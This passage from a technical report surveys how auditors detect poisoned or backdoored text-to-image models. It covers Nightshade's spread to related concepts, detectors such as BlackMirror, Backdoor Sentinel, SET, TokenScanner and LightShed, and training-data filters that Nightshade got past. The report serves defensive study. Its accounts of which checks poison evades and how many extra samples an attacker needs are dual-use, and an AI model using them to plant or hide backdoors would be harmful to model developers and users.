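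Images from the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together. If an auditor generates m images per prompt and their results have a correlation of ρ, the total number of images needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four images per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, a requirement of 28 images would rise to 45. It is therefore better to use many prompts with one or two images each.

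An auditor who only wants to know whether the related concepts are worse as a group can use far fewer images. Two images of each of 20 related concepts, 40 in total, are enough to detect an average failure rate of 22%, but they won't show which concepts are damaged.

### Signs of planted damage

A high failure rate shows that something is wrong, but not that anyone planted it. The case for planted images is much stronger if the suspect model fails more often than the reference model, if related concepts turn into the same wrong thing, if the damage fades with distance from the targeted concept, and if it persists across rewordings of the prompt.

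The auditor should examine what the wrong images show as closely as how often the model fails. Ordinary mistakes tend to differ from concept to concept, with a husky becoming a malamute and a wolf becoming a coyote. If huskies, puppies and wolves all become cats, the failures probably share one cause. If five concepts each had the same ten equally likely wrong answers, one answer would be the most common for all five by chance only about once in 10,000 times. Real mistakes are not equally likely, and a cat is a natural one for a dog, so the auditor should check how often the reference model makes it. The Nightshade distance table doesn't show how often this pattern occurs, because it counts failures without recording what the model drew instead.

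Fading with distance is easiest to see when the auditor compares whole bands of concepts. A single undamaged neighbour means little.

Nightshade's damage also persisted across wordings. Besides testing short prompts, Shan and colleagues put the targeted concept into 20 prompts of more than 30 words from Midjourney's showcase, and over 80% of the resulting images still failed. A fault that appears only with "a photo of a husky" more likely comes from that phrase than from the concept.

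An auditor with the model's weights can also map which parts of a picture are most strongly tied to a word. The team did this for Stable Diffusion 2. In the clean model, the map for "hat" had the shape of a hat. After 200 poison samples, it had the shape of a banana, the destination concept. The word was still strongly linked to an object, whereas a model that had simply forgotten the word would probably produce a weak or scattered map.

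### Other causes that look similar

| Cause | Worse than the reference model? | What appears instead | Concepts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted images | Yes | Usually one particular concept | The target and its neighbours |
| Scarce training data | Usually not | Varied or generic images | Rare concepts of any kind |
| Biased training data | Only if the bias is new | A stereotyped feature or subject | Often a group of related concepts |
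| Fine-tuning damage | Yes | Poor images, or the look of the new data | Often controls as well |
| Concept erasure | Yes | Often something generic | The erased concept and its neighbours |

Scarce data is usually the easiest fault to rule out, because the reference model has the same weakness. In LAION-Aesthetic, "night" appears in about 1.3 million captions and "alien" in about 52,000, so a model has far fewer examples from which to learn what an alien looks like. But concepts with little data are also the easiest to poison, so an auditor who finds that a concept is rare still has to check whether the suspect model draws it worse than the reference model does.

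Biased data can produce most of the same signs. Clean SDXL added eyeglasses to about a quarter of the images that Duan and colleagues generated for prompts about "old" people. The same bias would probably affect "grandmother" and "pensioner", weaken for less related words and persist when the prompts are reworded. Clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 added eyeglasses far less often, so an auditor who used it as the reference for SDXL could easily mistake an ordinary bias for an attack. An earlier checkpoint of the same model is a much better reference.

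A new bias can come from data that nobody has tampered with. If a toy company launched a popular robot called Husky, the next version of a generator might draw robots when asked for huskies. An attack can also build on an existing bias. Duan and colleagues note that one kind of preference training can reinforce a planted feature only if the model already draws it occasionally, so the result may look like a natural tendency that has grown stronger.

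Fine-tuning can make a model forget things that were missing from the new data. A developer who fine-tunes on car photographs may find that animals, buildings and paintings all get worse, or that everything starts to look like a car advertisement. Damage to the controls would point to this explanation but would not rule out poisoning, because the CISPA team's planted memes also spread to trucks when the training included no clean images. The best check is to fine-tune the reference model on a similar amount of data known to be clean, since any damage that appears in both models is a side effect of training.

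Concept erasure is harder to distinguish from an attack, since it also harms related concepts more than distant ones. The subject is one clue, because developers mostly erase things like nudity, celebrities and the styles of living artists, and have little reason to erase huskies. The replacement is another, since an erased concept is often replaced by something generic rather than one particular thing. These clues are not conclusive, because a developer can redirect an erased concept to an unrelated one, and the resulting images may look the same as those from an attack. To determine the cause, the auditor would have to ask the developer or see the training records.

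In a commercial service, faults may also come from software that rewrites prompts or filters images. An accidental batch of wrong captions could produce every sign of planting, because the model learns from mislabelled images in the same way whether or not the mislabelling was deliberate. Images can show that a concept has moved towards another one, but showing that someone intended this takes evidence from the data or from the people who handled it.

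### Healthy neighbours do not clear the target

An auditor who suspects "dog" has to test "dog" itself, even if "puppy", "husky" and "wolf" look normal. In the CISPA team's follow-up, one clean dog photograph restored the neighbours, but the targeted concept, "cat", still produced the meme, so testing only the neighbours would have missed the corruption.

Other attacks, such as Chen and Zhu's lightest backdoor, barely spread, and attackers can deliberately reduce spread. The number of poisoned samples also matters. Even 50 Nightshade samples ruined most images of the target concept, but the published figures for damage at different distances from the target start at 100 samples, so nobody has shown how much 50 samples damage related concepts.

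Small samples can also miss damage. If none of 28 husky images fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10% at the 95% confidence level. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% one would take about 220 images.

A clean result for the neighbours should therefore lower suspicion only moderately. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that someone has poisoned "dog" and assumes that half of such attacks spread. If the test catches 90% of the attacks that spread and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 6%. The one-half figure is only illustrative, as there is no good estimate of the real share. If fewer attacks spread, a clean result would lower the suspicion less.

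## Finding corruption when the targeted concept is unknown

An auditor who doesn't know which concept was targeted has to search the whole model. Testing a random list of everyday concepts is a reasonable start, because when corruption spreads to related concepts, the list is much more likely to include a damaged one. Researchers have also built detectors that look for planted behaviour without being given the target. An auditor's choice of detector depends on their access to the model. Black-box access means seeing only prompts and images, grey-box access adds some signals from inside the model, and white-box access includes the full weights.

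Most of these detectors target trigger backdoors, which attackers design not to affect other prompts. Many are filters that check one prompt at a time, so they can detect a secret trigger only when somebody types it. An auditor can more easily test for a poisoned everyday word by running a long list of ordinary words through the filter.

Several filters learn what normal behaviour looks like from everyday prompts run on the suspect model itself. This is safe if the model has a secret trigger, but if someone has poisoned an everyday concept such as "dog", some of the resulting images are already corrupted, and the filter may learn to treat the corruption as normal.

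### Images that look too much alike

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a black-box filter that makes several copies of a user's prompt and adds a different unrelated phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". The filter generates an image from each version and blocks the prompt if the images are too similar. A clean model's images should change a lot with the added phrase, while a trigger should keep producing the attacker's picture.

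This works if the trigger replaces the whole picture, but not if it only turns a dog into a cat, because the pose, lighting and background still vary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, found that average similarity rose from 0.817 for clean prompts to 0.945 for triggered ones when an attack planted one fixed picture, but only from 0.748 to 0.757 when an attack replaced dogs with cats. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that UFID was 92% accurate against a fixed-picture attack but only 51% accurate against one with a localised change, where guessing would score 50%.

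UFID would therefore probably miss both a model that draws varied cats for "dog" and the damage to "husky". It might do better against an attack like the CISPA team's, which made "cat" produce variants of a single meme. Neither case appears to have been tested.

### Objects that appear or go missing

BlackMirror is also a black-box filter for trigger backdoors, but it compares the contents of each picture with the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a husky in the snow beside a fence" and the model draws a cat in the snow beside a fence. A language model first lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model then lists the objects in the image K times, and the filter keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists:

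O_res = {o : Σₖ 1[o ∈ Oₖ] ≥ ⌈K/2⌉}

Here Oₖ is the kth list, and the sum counts how many lists contain object o. If O_ins is the set of objects in the prompt, the filter sorts everything into three groups:

O_safe = O_ins ∩ O_res
O_new = O_res \ O_safe
O_lost = O_ins \ O_safe

In the example, the snow and fence are safe, the cat is new and the husky is lost. Clean models also add and omit things, so the filter next checks whether the change persists. It randomly removes safe objects from the prompt, giving variants such as "a husky in the snow", and generates N new images. For each suspicious object, it asks the vision-language model whether the object is present. If sᵢ(o) is the probability of "yes" for image i, the scores are

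s_new(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ(o)
s_lost(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ(o))

The filter flags the prompt if the highest score for any new or lost object exceeds 0.999. N is 5 by default. Without this second stage, the filter wrongly flagged 93% of clean prompts on average. Parallel checks test for pasted-in patches and changes of style.

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted prompts that the filter flagged.

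| Attack | Planted change | Precision | Recall | False alarms on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 83.3% | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit | Cat becomes zebra | 85.7% | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| PaaS | Dog becomes cat | 100% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | Dog becomes cat | 96.2% | 100% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | One fixed picture | 66.7% | 100% | 28.1% |
| BadT2I | Added patch | 85.7% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
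| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 83.3% | 100% | 20.0% |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 77.4% | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| Average | | 84.8% | 95.4% | 15.1% |

On the same attacks, UFID averaged 67.0% precision and 79.6% recall, and it falsely flagged 48.8% of clean prompts. BlackMirror's percentages are consistent with about 50 scored prompts per attack, so changing a single verdict would move most of these rates by several points.

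Comparing the whole image with the prompt also missed local changes. When BadT2I replaced dogs with cats, the average CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, fell only from 0.321 to 0.305. When it turned pictures black and white, the score fell by less than 0.002. The fixed-picture attack lowered the score much more, from 0.292 to 0.198.

BlackMirror's approach could work on an ordinary poisoned word, since it needs only a prompt that brings out the corruption. Some triggers in the tests were everyday words, such as "latte" for VillanDiffusion. But BlackMirror does not report whether related words such as "cappuccino" were affected, or whether the filter would have caught them.

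Because its threshold is strict, the method is likely to miss the more distant neighbours. Exceeding 0.999 requires the planted change to be almost certain in all five variants and to appear in the original image. If each image of a concept fails with probability p, independently of the others and always in the same way, the chance of flagging the concept is about p⁶. At the failure rates for 300 Nightshade samples, that chance is 83% for the targeted concept, 46% for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6, and 3% for those at 6 to 9. A threshold of 0.5 would catch more neighbours, but it raised the false alarm rate to between 28% and 50% in the object-replacement tests.

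Two other settings would need changing for this kind of audit. To allow for synonyms, the filter treats two objects as the same if one is a subset or typical example of the other. It could miss a husky that has turned into a poodle, because both are dogs. This may also explain why recall was only 52% in a further test that replaced motorbikes with bicycles. The vision-language model chooses a style from six options, which include pixel art and watercolour but not cubism or cartoon, so it would probably miss a cubist prompt that now produces cartoons.

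BlackMirror took about 25 seconds per prompt on two consumer graphics cards, so a list of 2,000 concepts would take around 14 hours.

### Mapping a model's ordinary failures

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for anything an image generator draws badly, whatever the cause. It starts with 758 subjects, including objects, and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. The search tests each subject alone, then with one attribute, then with two. It generates 25 images for each combination, and a vision-language model picks the best description of each image from several options. A combination fails if fewer than 80% of the answers are correct.

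If "dog" fails, the search skips "jumping dog" and everything else built on "dog". A second shortcut is to test likely failures first, using a small model that predicts success rates from text embeddings. The model learns from each new batch of results and roughly doubled the speed at which the team found failures.

The full search of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 11 million images, but an auditor looking for poisoned words could stop after the first layer, which tests 758 single subjects with 25 images each, or 18,950 images in total. The 80% threshold is also better than BlackMirror's for detecting partial damage. A concept that fails 55% of the time would almost certainly be flagged, and one that fails 22% of the time would be flagged about 48% of the time. A healthy concept with a 5% failure rate would be flagged about once in 800 tests. These estimates assume an accurate judge. In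 the team's checks, the judge agreed with people on 96% of questions about the main subject.

The main problem is that released models nobody suspects of being poisoned fail many of these tests. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 subjects and SDXL Turbo on 91. Chen and colleagues link many of the failures to scarce training data, although "badminton" and "sensor" failed despite being fairly common. An auditor could easily overlook one more failure among 162, so they have to run the same search on a reference model and look for subjects on which the audited model does worse.

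The word list also limits what the search can show about spread, because it includes general terms such as "tower" and deliberately leaves out specific ones such as "Eiffel Tower". By the same rule, it would probably include "dog" but few individual breeds. An auditor could add breeds, and the predictor might then be useful in a way its designers did not test. If "husky" and "puppy" had failed, it could learn to select words with similar embeddings next. It would still not check whether the failures had a common cause.

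### Sudden changes in the noise estimates

The grey-box method in *Backdoor Sentinel* uses the generator's noise estimates. In a clean model, these estimates usually change smoothly from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger can cause a sudden jump as it pushes the picture towards the attacker's target. They measure the change as

TNCₜ(c) = MSE(ε̂ₜ(c), ε̂ₜ₋₁(c))

where ε̂ₜ(c) is the noise estimate for prompt c at step t, and MSE is the average squared difference. They first run 500 clean prompts to find the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at each step. The method then flags a prompt if, at any step it monitors,

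TNCₜ(c) > μₜ + kₜσₜ

The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5 to 6 and is higher at steps where clean prompts vary less, which reduces false alarms in the steadier later steps.

Across five trigger attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method was 86.1% accurate on average, compared with 64.5% for UFID. Its average AUROC was 90.8%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. On SDXL, average accuracy fell to 78.5% over four attacks. On Stable Diffusion 3, which is trained with flow matching, the team had to measure changes in the partly generated image instead, and accuracy was 81.1% over two attacks.

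The researchers propose the method for cases where a company won't share its model's weights. Under a contract, the company would give an auditor its noise logs and a small set of clean prompts. The auditor would report which prompts look suspicious and at which steps, and the company would retrain the model on those steps. If the company feared that the logs could help someone copy its model, a secure part of a processor could analyse the logs, release only the result and then delete them. The researchers did not build or test this secure version.

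The logs must match the model's settings. Accuracy dropped sharply when the auditor's baseline used a different guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. It recovered when the two scales matched.

The method's clean baseline is a weakness when the targeted word is ordinary. The company may supply dog prompts as clean examples because it doesn't know that "dog" is corrupted. Any jumps those prompts cause would raise the baseline's mean and standard deviation, making the same jumps harder to detect later. But the exact choice of clean data seems to matter little. Against one attack, a baseline from pictures of faces worked about as well as one from varied everyday scenes, with 94.5% and 93.8% accuracy. An auditor could therefore build separate baselines from unrelated subjects, such as faces and buildings, and compare the results, since a single poisoned concept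 would be unlikely to affect both baselines.

It is less clear whether an ordinary poisoned word causes jumps. *Backdoor Sentinel* cites Nightshade, but its experiments cover only trigger backdoors. A model that has thoroughly learned to draw cats for "dog" might do so as smoothly as it draws them for "cat". Generation could be less stable for a partly corrupted related word such as "wolf", if the model starts drawing one animal and switches to the other. Testing this would require only a poisoned model and its noise logs.

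### Scaling the attention scores

With white-box access, an auditor can look at how the words of a prompt influence the picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, built a detector called SET that deliberately disturbs the cross-attention layers. If S holds the scores for how relevant each word is to each region and V holds the information that the words contribute, the altered output is

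R^λ = softmax(λS)V

Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Raising λ above 1 concentrates attention on the highest-scoring words, and lowering it spreads attention more evenly. SET tries five values of λ between 0.2 and 20 and records how much the output changes at several layers and steps. It learns the usual pattern from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose pattern differs too much from it.

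SET was designed to detect trigger prompts, including natural-looking ones. Over five attacks, it averaged 95.1% AUROC and 84.8% accuracy. One attack used sentence structure as the trigger, so the prompts contained no odd word to find. Against this attack, SET's AUROC was 92.9% but its accuracy was only 64.9%, which suggests that it ranked the prompts well but its cut-off was poorly chosen.

The results also depended heavily on the number of clean prompts. Average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 prompts, 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. An auditor who doesn't know the attack can't find the right number by trial and error. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) later tested SET with 1,000 clean prompts on 15 attack settings and got an average AUROC of 79.5%.

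SET might respond to a corrupted everyday word, but there appears to be no published test of this. Its clean examples have the same weakness as those in *Backdoor Sentinel*, but a few corrupted captions might do little harm because SET allows some clean examples to fall outside the normal range.

### Scanning the vocabulary

TokenScanner needs no suspicious prompt and generates no images. It was built for LoRAs, small add-on files that change a generator's weights, for example to teach it a new character or style. People share large numbers of them online, and one may contain a hidden trigger. The scanner inserts each entry in the text encoder's vocabulary, called a token, into four short templates such as "a photo of" followed by the token. It then calculates how strongly the add-on responds:

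S(w) = median(‖ΔW_K h‖ · ‖ΔW_V h‖)

Here h is the token's embedding, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the add-on's changes to two sets of cross-attention weights. The median is over the templates and layers. If the add-on also changes the text encoder, the scanner measures how far each token's embedding has moved.

Trigger backdoors can also spread a little to words with embeddings similar to the trigger's, for the same reason that corruption spreads to related concepts. Liu and Zhang found that the highest-scoring tokens included both the trigger and its neighbours, and that most of those neighbours could also set off the backdoor. For example, if the trigger was "fashion", "fashionable" might also score highly.

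To decide whether an add-on is suspicious, the scanner divides the sum of its five highest token scores by the sum of its 20 highest. It compares this ratio, and the largest embedding shift if there is one, with the values for harmless add-ons. In tests on 840 backdoored and 840 harmless add-ons, it caught 96.6% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the harmless ones. The top-scoring token was part of the trigger 89.4% of the time, and at least one of the top five tokens was part of it 99.4% of the time. A scan took 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, excluding the time to load the model.

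The ratio can miss corruption that spreads to many tokens. It is close to 1 when only five tokens respond strongly, but falls to 0.25, its lowest possible value, when 20 respond equally. A poisoned "dog" that also affected many breeds and other animals could therefore produce a low ratio and look harmless. Liu and Zhang found a similar problem when they tested newer model designs. One password-like trigger raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, and detection got worse until they increased the group size from 5 to 1,000. An auditor wouldn't know the right size in advance and would have to try several.

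Nightshade-style poisoning of a full model is even harder to find. The scanner can use the ΔW obtained by subtracting a clean base model's weights from the suspect's. But a trigger's score generally rises with the share of training prompts that contain it, and in the Nightshade distance test the poison made up less than 1% of the data. Training would also have changed the weights for thousands of other words, so "dog" might not stand out. The scanner has a better chance with an add-on trained on a small set of images, where a few poisoned ones can make up a large share.

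A word can also score high without being corrupted. For example, a harmless add-on for drawing a particular husky would respond strongly to whatever word activates it. So the auditor still has to generate images from the highest-scoring tokens and compare them with the base model's.

### The closest published tests

EvilEdit is the closest to a poisoned everyday word among the attacks that several of these studies have in common. It edits a model's weights so that a phrase many users might type, such as "beautiful cat", produces a different animal, though the attacker wants plain "cat" to keep working.

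| Detector | Access | Result against EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | Black-box | AUROC of 49.5% in *Backdoor Sentinel* and 49.0% in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* |
| BlackMirror | Black-box | Caught 85.7%, with 10.3% false alarms |
| Noise consistency | Grey-box | AUROC of 80.4% |
| SET | White-box | AUROC of 83.4%, or 64.1% in Liu and Zhang's test |
| TokenScanner's prompt filter | White-box | AUROC of 99.9% |

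The TokenScanner figure is for a separate version that scores the tokens of a given prompt and can handle full models. Much of its advantage comes from the clean base model, which it requires. Subtracting that model leaves only the changes EvilEdit made to a small number of weights, while ordinary training would leave many more changes.

EvilEdit may also be hard to detect because it doesn't always work. In the model that Wang and colleagues later repaired, the planted animal appeared in only 47% of triggered images. A poisoned word's neighbours could be hard to detect for the same reason if they fail only about half the time.

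None of these studies tested a detector on an everyday word corrupted together with its neighbours. Liu and Zhang came closest by examining tokens near a trigger, but they did not measure how the effect changed with distance from the trigger or use the neighbours' meanings to decide whether an add-on was suspicious.

### Counting related words together

An auditor could combine weak signals from words with related meanings. None of the detectors above does this, and the idea would need testing on models with known poison.

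The auditor would generate a few images for each concept on a long list and count the failures. For each concept c, they would then add up the results for the concepts closest to it and compare the total with what the reference model's failure rates predict:

Z(c) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − m pⱼ) / √(Σⱼ m pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

The sums run over c and its neighbours. For each concept j, xⱼ is the number of failures in m images from the suspect model, and pⱼ is the reference model's failure rate. Z is how many standard deviations the group's total failures are above the expected number.

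The SDXL distance table shows how much this could help. Suppose the auditor generates two images of each of the 2,000 concepts from the model with 100 Nightshade samples. The table's failure rates are 22% for the 52 concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 and 5% for the 1,929 healthy ones. At those rates, both images would fail for only two or three of the 52 concepts and for about five of the healthy ones, so a list of double failures would reveal little about the outer neighbours. Taken together, the 52 concepts would produce about 23 failures in 104 images, which is eight standard deviations above the usual five.

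A real search would be harder, because the auditor wouldn't know where to centre the group. A group of 40 concepts around "wolf" might include 20 damaged and 20 healthy concepts. With two images each, the group would have about 11 failures, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected four. Testing a group around each of 2,000 concepts requires a cut-off of roughly four standard deviations, so this group would narrowly miss it. The auditor could retest the highest-scoring groups on new images.

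A fixed cut-off is only a rough guide because the groups overlap and the counts are small. The auditor could set a better one by shuffling the results among concepts with similar ordinary failure rates, recalculating Z for every group and recording the highest value. Repeating this 1,000 times would show how high the largest Z tends to be by chance alone. Epidemiologists use a similar method to find disease clusters.

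Shuffling does not account for harmless reasons why related words fail together. The judge may confuse all the dog breeds, or the model may have been trained on few pictures of any of them. Running the same search on a fresh batch of images from the reference model would show which clusters were already present in that model. New clusters can also come from ordinary retraining, so the auditor should check whether all the words in the group now produce the same wrong thing.

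The auditor should use the reference model's text encoder to find the neighbours, because poisoning can change the suspect model's embeddings. Embedding distance would still miss links such as the one between "a dragon" and "fantasy art". A second search could group concepts by the similarity of the reference model's pictures of them, but this would add more groups to test and raise the cut-off slightly.

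The same approach could improve the existing detectors. BlackMirror could average its score for "cat" across prompts for huskies, wolves and puppies and compare the average with the reference model's, instead of requiring a cat in every image for "husky". TokenScanner could check whether the highest-scoring tokens are similar in meaning, which might have caught the trigger that affected more than 900 neighbours. Harmless add-ons would still cause false alarms, because the words they are meant to change have neighbours too.

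Grouping adds nothing if the attack hardly spreads, so the auditor should also retest every concept for which both images failed, even if its neighbours look healthy. In the example with 100 Nightshade samples, both images of the targeted concept would fail about 72% of the time, if the concept was on the list.

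## Checking the training data for planted images

An auditor with access to the training data can search it directly for planted images instead of inferring their presence from the model's outputs. The search should cover the stored copies the developer trained on, because the images at a public dataset's web links may have changed since the developer downloaded them.

### Five checks that Nightshade got past

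Shan and colleagues tested five checks against Nightshade, and none stopped the attack. They gave the developer an advantage by assuming it knew how the attack worked and had the model the attacker used to make the poison. They planted 300 samples for each targeted concept. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned samples that a check caught, and precision is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

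| Check | What it does | Result against Nightshade | Drop in failure rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Removes pairs that a clean model predicts badly | 73% precision, 47% recall | Under 5% |
| Image-caption alignment | Removes pairs whose caption fits the image poorly | 63% precision, 47% recall | Under 4% |
| Recaptioning | Replaces every caption | New captions often still named the targeted concept or a related one | Under 6% |
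| Gradient outliers | Looks for pairs that would change the model in an unusual way | Under 32% recall | – |
| Concept frequency | Looks for concepts that have become more common | Under 30% change for over 91% of targeted concepts | – |

The loss, alignment and gradient checks all had a false positive rate of 10%, so each would also throw away one clean image in ten.

The loss check runs every image-caption pair through a clean model and measures how badly it estimates the added noise. A Nightshade image captioned "dog" should produce a large error, because the generator's compressed version of it resembles a cat. But web data is full of odd pictures and vague captions that also produce large errors. Shan and colleagues warn that removing such examples would probably harm the model, since they help it learn rare cases.

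In practice, precision would be lower than these figures. A filter with 47% recall and a 10% false positive rate can reach 73% precision only if more than a third of the images it scores are poison. If a developer ran it on 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poison samples, it would flag 141 poison samples and 10,000 clean pairs, for a precision of about 1.4%.

Alignment filtering, which uses a model such as CLIP, works much better on crude poison, with 91% precision and 89% recall against simple mislabelled pairs. It fails against Nightshade because the disguise is designed for a different kind of software. A generator's image compressor learns to reconstruct pictures, which makes it sensitive to fine detail, while an alignment model learns to match pictures with text and depends more on broad features. The altered pixels change the compressed image a lot, but CLIP still classifies a picture of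 a dog as a dog. Shan and colleagues suggest that a developer could build an alignment model that responds to the same details as the generator, but they did not try it.

Recaptioning can repair a mislabelled pair, but Nightshade's captions are already accurate. BLIP, the captioning model in the test, described the visible dog, and the generator still learned from the hidden cat. Recaptioning might even widen the damage, because changing "dog" to "husky" in a caption would make the poison act directly on a related concept.

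The gradient check calculates how each pair would change the model's weights, draws a boundary around most of the results, and flags whatever falls outside. Nightshade's samples may be hard to find this way because they all change the weights in much the same way. Searching for tight clusters of similar gradients might work better than searching for isolated ones, although it would also flag ordinary near-duplicates.

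### Counting concepts

Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion, and compared how often each concept appeared. Neither sample contained poison, but over ten repeats, an average of more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poison samples to the training data of the model they trained from scratch usually changed the targeted concept's frequency by less than 30%. A frequency check that flags changes above 30% would therefore flag many unpoisoned concepts and miss most of the poisoned ones.

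But a fixed 30% alarm is a poor choice, because chance affects rare words far more than common ones. If a word appears about n times in each sample, the typical difference between the two counts, as a share of n, is

√(2/n)

That is 30% for a word with 22 appearances but 4.5% for a word with 1,000. For the more common word, 300 extra captions would be nearly seven standard deviations above the count expected by chance. An alarm adjusted to each word's variation would be much more sensitive.

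The team also reported this result only for the model trained from scratch on a million pairs. When a developer updates a finished model with 100,000 new pairs, 300 poison samples could raise a word's count from about 40 to 340, an increase the developer should be able to spot by counting words.

Shan and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the mix of subjects on the web changes with the news, fashions and the sources of the images. A word can therefore become eight times more common for innocent reasons. A sudden increase justifies inspecting a concept's images, but not deleting them.

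### Why removing half the poison barely helped

The loss and alignment filters had 47% recall, so they left 159 of the 300 poison samples in the data. That is enough to preserve most of Nightshade's effect on the targeted concept, since 100 samples made SDXL fail on that concept 85% of the time, compared with 97% for 300.

Concepts further from the target respond differently, because their damage is still rising at 300 samples. A cut from 300 samples to 159 would lower the failure rate for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 from about 55% to about 30%. Across the 2,000 concepts, the estimated excess failures outside the target would drop from 41 to about 26. These estimates are interpolated from the published figures, since the team measured the filters only by their effect on the targeted concept. If they are roughly right, even a weak filter prevents about a third of the damage from spread,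 though testing the word "dog" would show little of that improvement.

An attacker can make up for a filter by planting more. If the filter catches a share r of the poison, the attacker needs

1 / (1 − r)

times as many samples to leave the same number behind. At 47% recall that is less than twice as many. At the 89% recall of alignment filtering on mislabelled pairs, it is about nine times, so an attack that needs 500 surviving pairs would have to start with roughly 4,500. A filter therefore has to catch nearly everything before it makes much difference to a determined attacker.

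### A detector trained on Nightshade's own images

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, came much closer to that. Their detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images, missing about one in 5,000, and flagged no clean images in the test. At that rate, an attacker would need about 5,000 times as many altered images to get the same number into the training data.

LightShed looks for the alteration itself, whereas the earlier checks look for side effects of the poison, such as a high loss. Nightshade and Glaze are free to download, so the LightShed team could make as many altered examples as they needed by running the tools on ordinary pictures. They used these examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then produces an output from the compressed version. LightShed's autoencoder learns to discard the picture's subject and reconstruct only the pattern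 that the tool added.

For a new image, the software rebuilds a suspected pattern δ̂ and computes its Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its values are:

H(δ̂) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the pattern with value i. If the image is clean, the network should find almost nothing, so the pattern is close to blank and its entropy is near zero. If someone has altered the image, the pattern contains a range of values and its entropy is higher. LightShed flags anything above about 0.07. To clean a flagged image, it subtracts the pattern.

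LightShed detects only alterations to the pixels, so an ordinary cat photograph captioned "dog" should pass. An auditor therefore also needs alignment filtering to catch this cruder kind of poison. The LightShed team shares its code by email request, for research only.

### Why the alterations are detectable

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a December 2025 study from the University of California, Davis, examined what LightShed responds to. The researchers compared four versions of each of nine pictures in different styles: clean, altered by Glaze, altered by Nightshade, and altered by both. Inside LightShed's network, the four versions of a picture clustered together, with the clean and Nightshade versions forming separate groups within the cluster. The altered images produced the most extra activity in the second and third layers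 and little in the deeper ones.

The alterations also depend on the picture's edges, curves and shading. A frequency analysis, which separates broad shapes from fine detail, showed that they add energy mostly in directions where the picture already has it. This helps to hide them from people, but it also gives them a regular structure that a network can learn. Random noise unrelated to the picture would give the network much less to learn from. Using both tools made an image easier to detect, so an artist who adds Glaze on top of Nightshade for extra protection may make the filter more likely to catch the image.

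### Patterns that LightShed was not trained on

Foerster and colleagues found that LightShed generalises across protection tools, so one model can recognise images from several of them. It did less well on patterns that the Davis researchers built to explore its limits. They combined six kinds of noise with six masks, which control where the noise appears, and eight strengths. They added each of the 288 combinations to the same clean picture, which gives 48 images for each kind of noise:

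| Noise | Share that LightShed flagged |
|---|---|
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| From Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Fine random noise | 77.1% |
| From Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random noise, enlarged | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged further | 0% |

The 93.8% for Nightshade is consistent with LightShed's 99.98%. The December study presents the 93.8% as a detection rate for protected images, but Martin, Chan and Ma make clear in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop version of the same work, that it comes from the masked combinations, some of which were very faint. Across all kinds of noise, LightShed flagged 30.6% of the images at the lowest strength and 72.2% at medium strengths.

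The low rate for enlarged random noise shows that LightShed can miss patterns unlike those in its training examples. That isn't a failure in itself, because nobody has shown that such noise would poison a model. The result for fine random noise is more worrying for a developer, because LightShed flagged 37 of the 48 images that contained it, although such noise gives an image no protection. Grainy photographs and scanned prints contain similar noise, and if they also trigger the detector, its false positive rate on varied web images could be well above zero.

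The workshop version adds a pattern that adapts to each picture's texture and varies between pictures. Martin and colleagues built it to test whether less predictable noise would escape detection. LightShed detected it at a rate between those for Glaze and Nightshade, so unpredictability alone was evidently not enough, at least with this design. The researchers did not test whether the pattern would disrupt training.

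A detector also becomes outdated as the tools change. According to the Glaze website, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 has since been released. If Nightshade changed in a similar way, the developer could use the public tool to make new examples and retrain the detector. Someone using a private method would give the developer no examples to train on.

### False alarms across a billion images

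Suppose a developer scans a billion images, of which 100,000 are Nightshade images. At a true positive rate of 99.98%, the detector finds 99,980 of them and misses 20. What the developer can do with the result depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 9% |
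| 0.01% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 99% |

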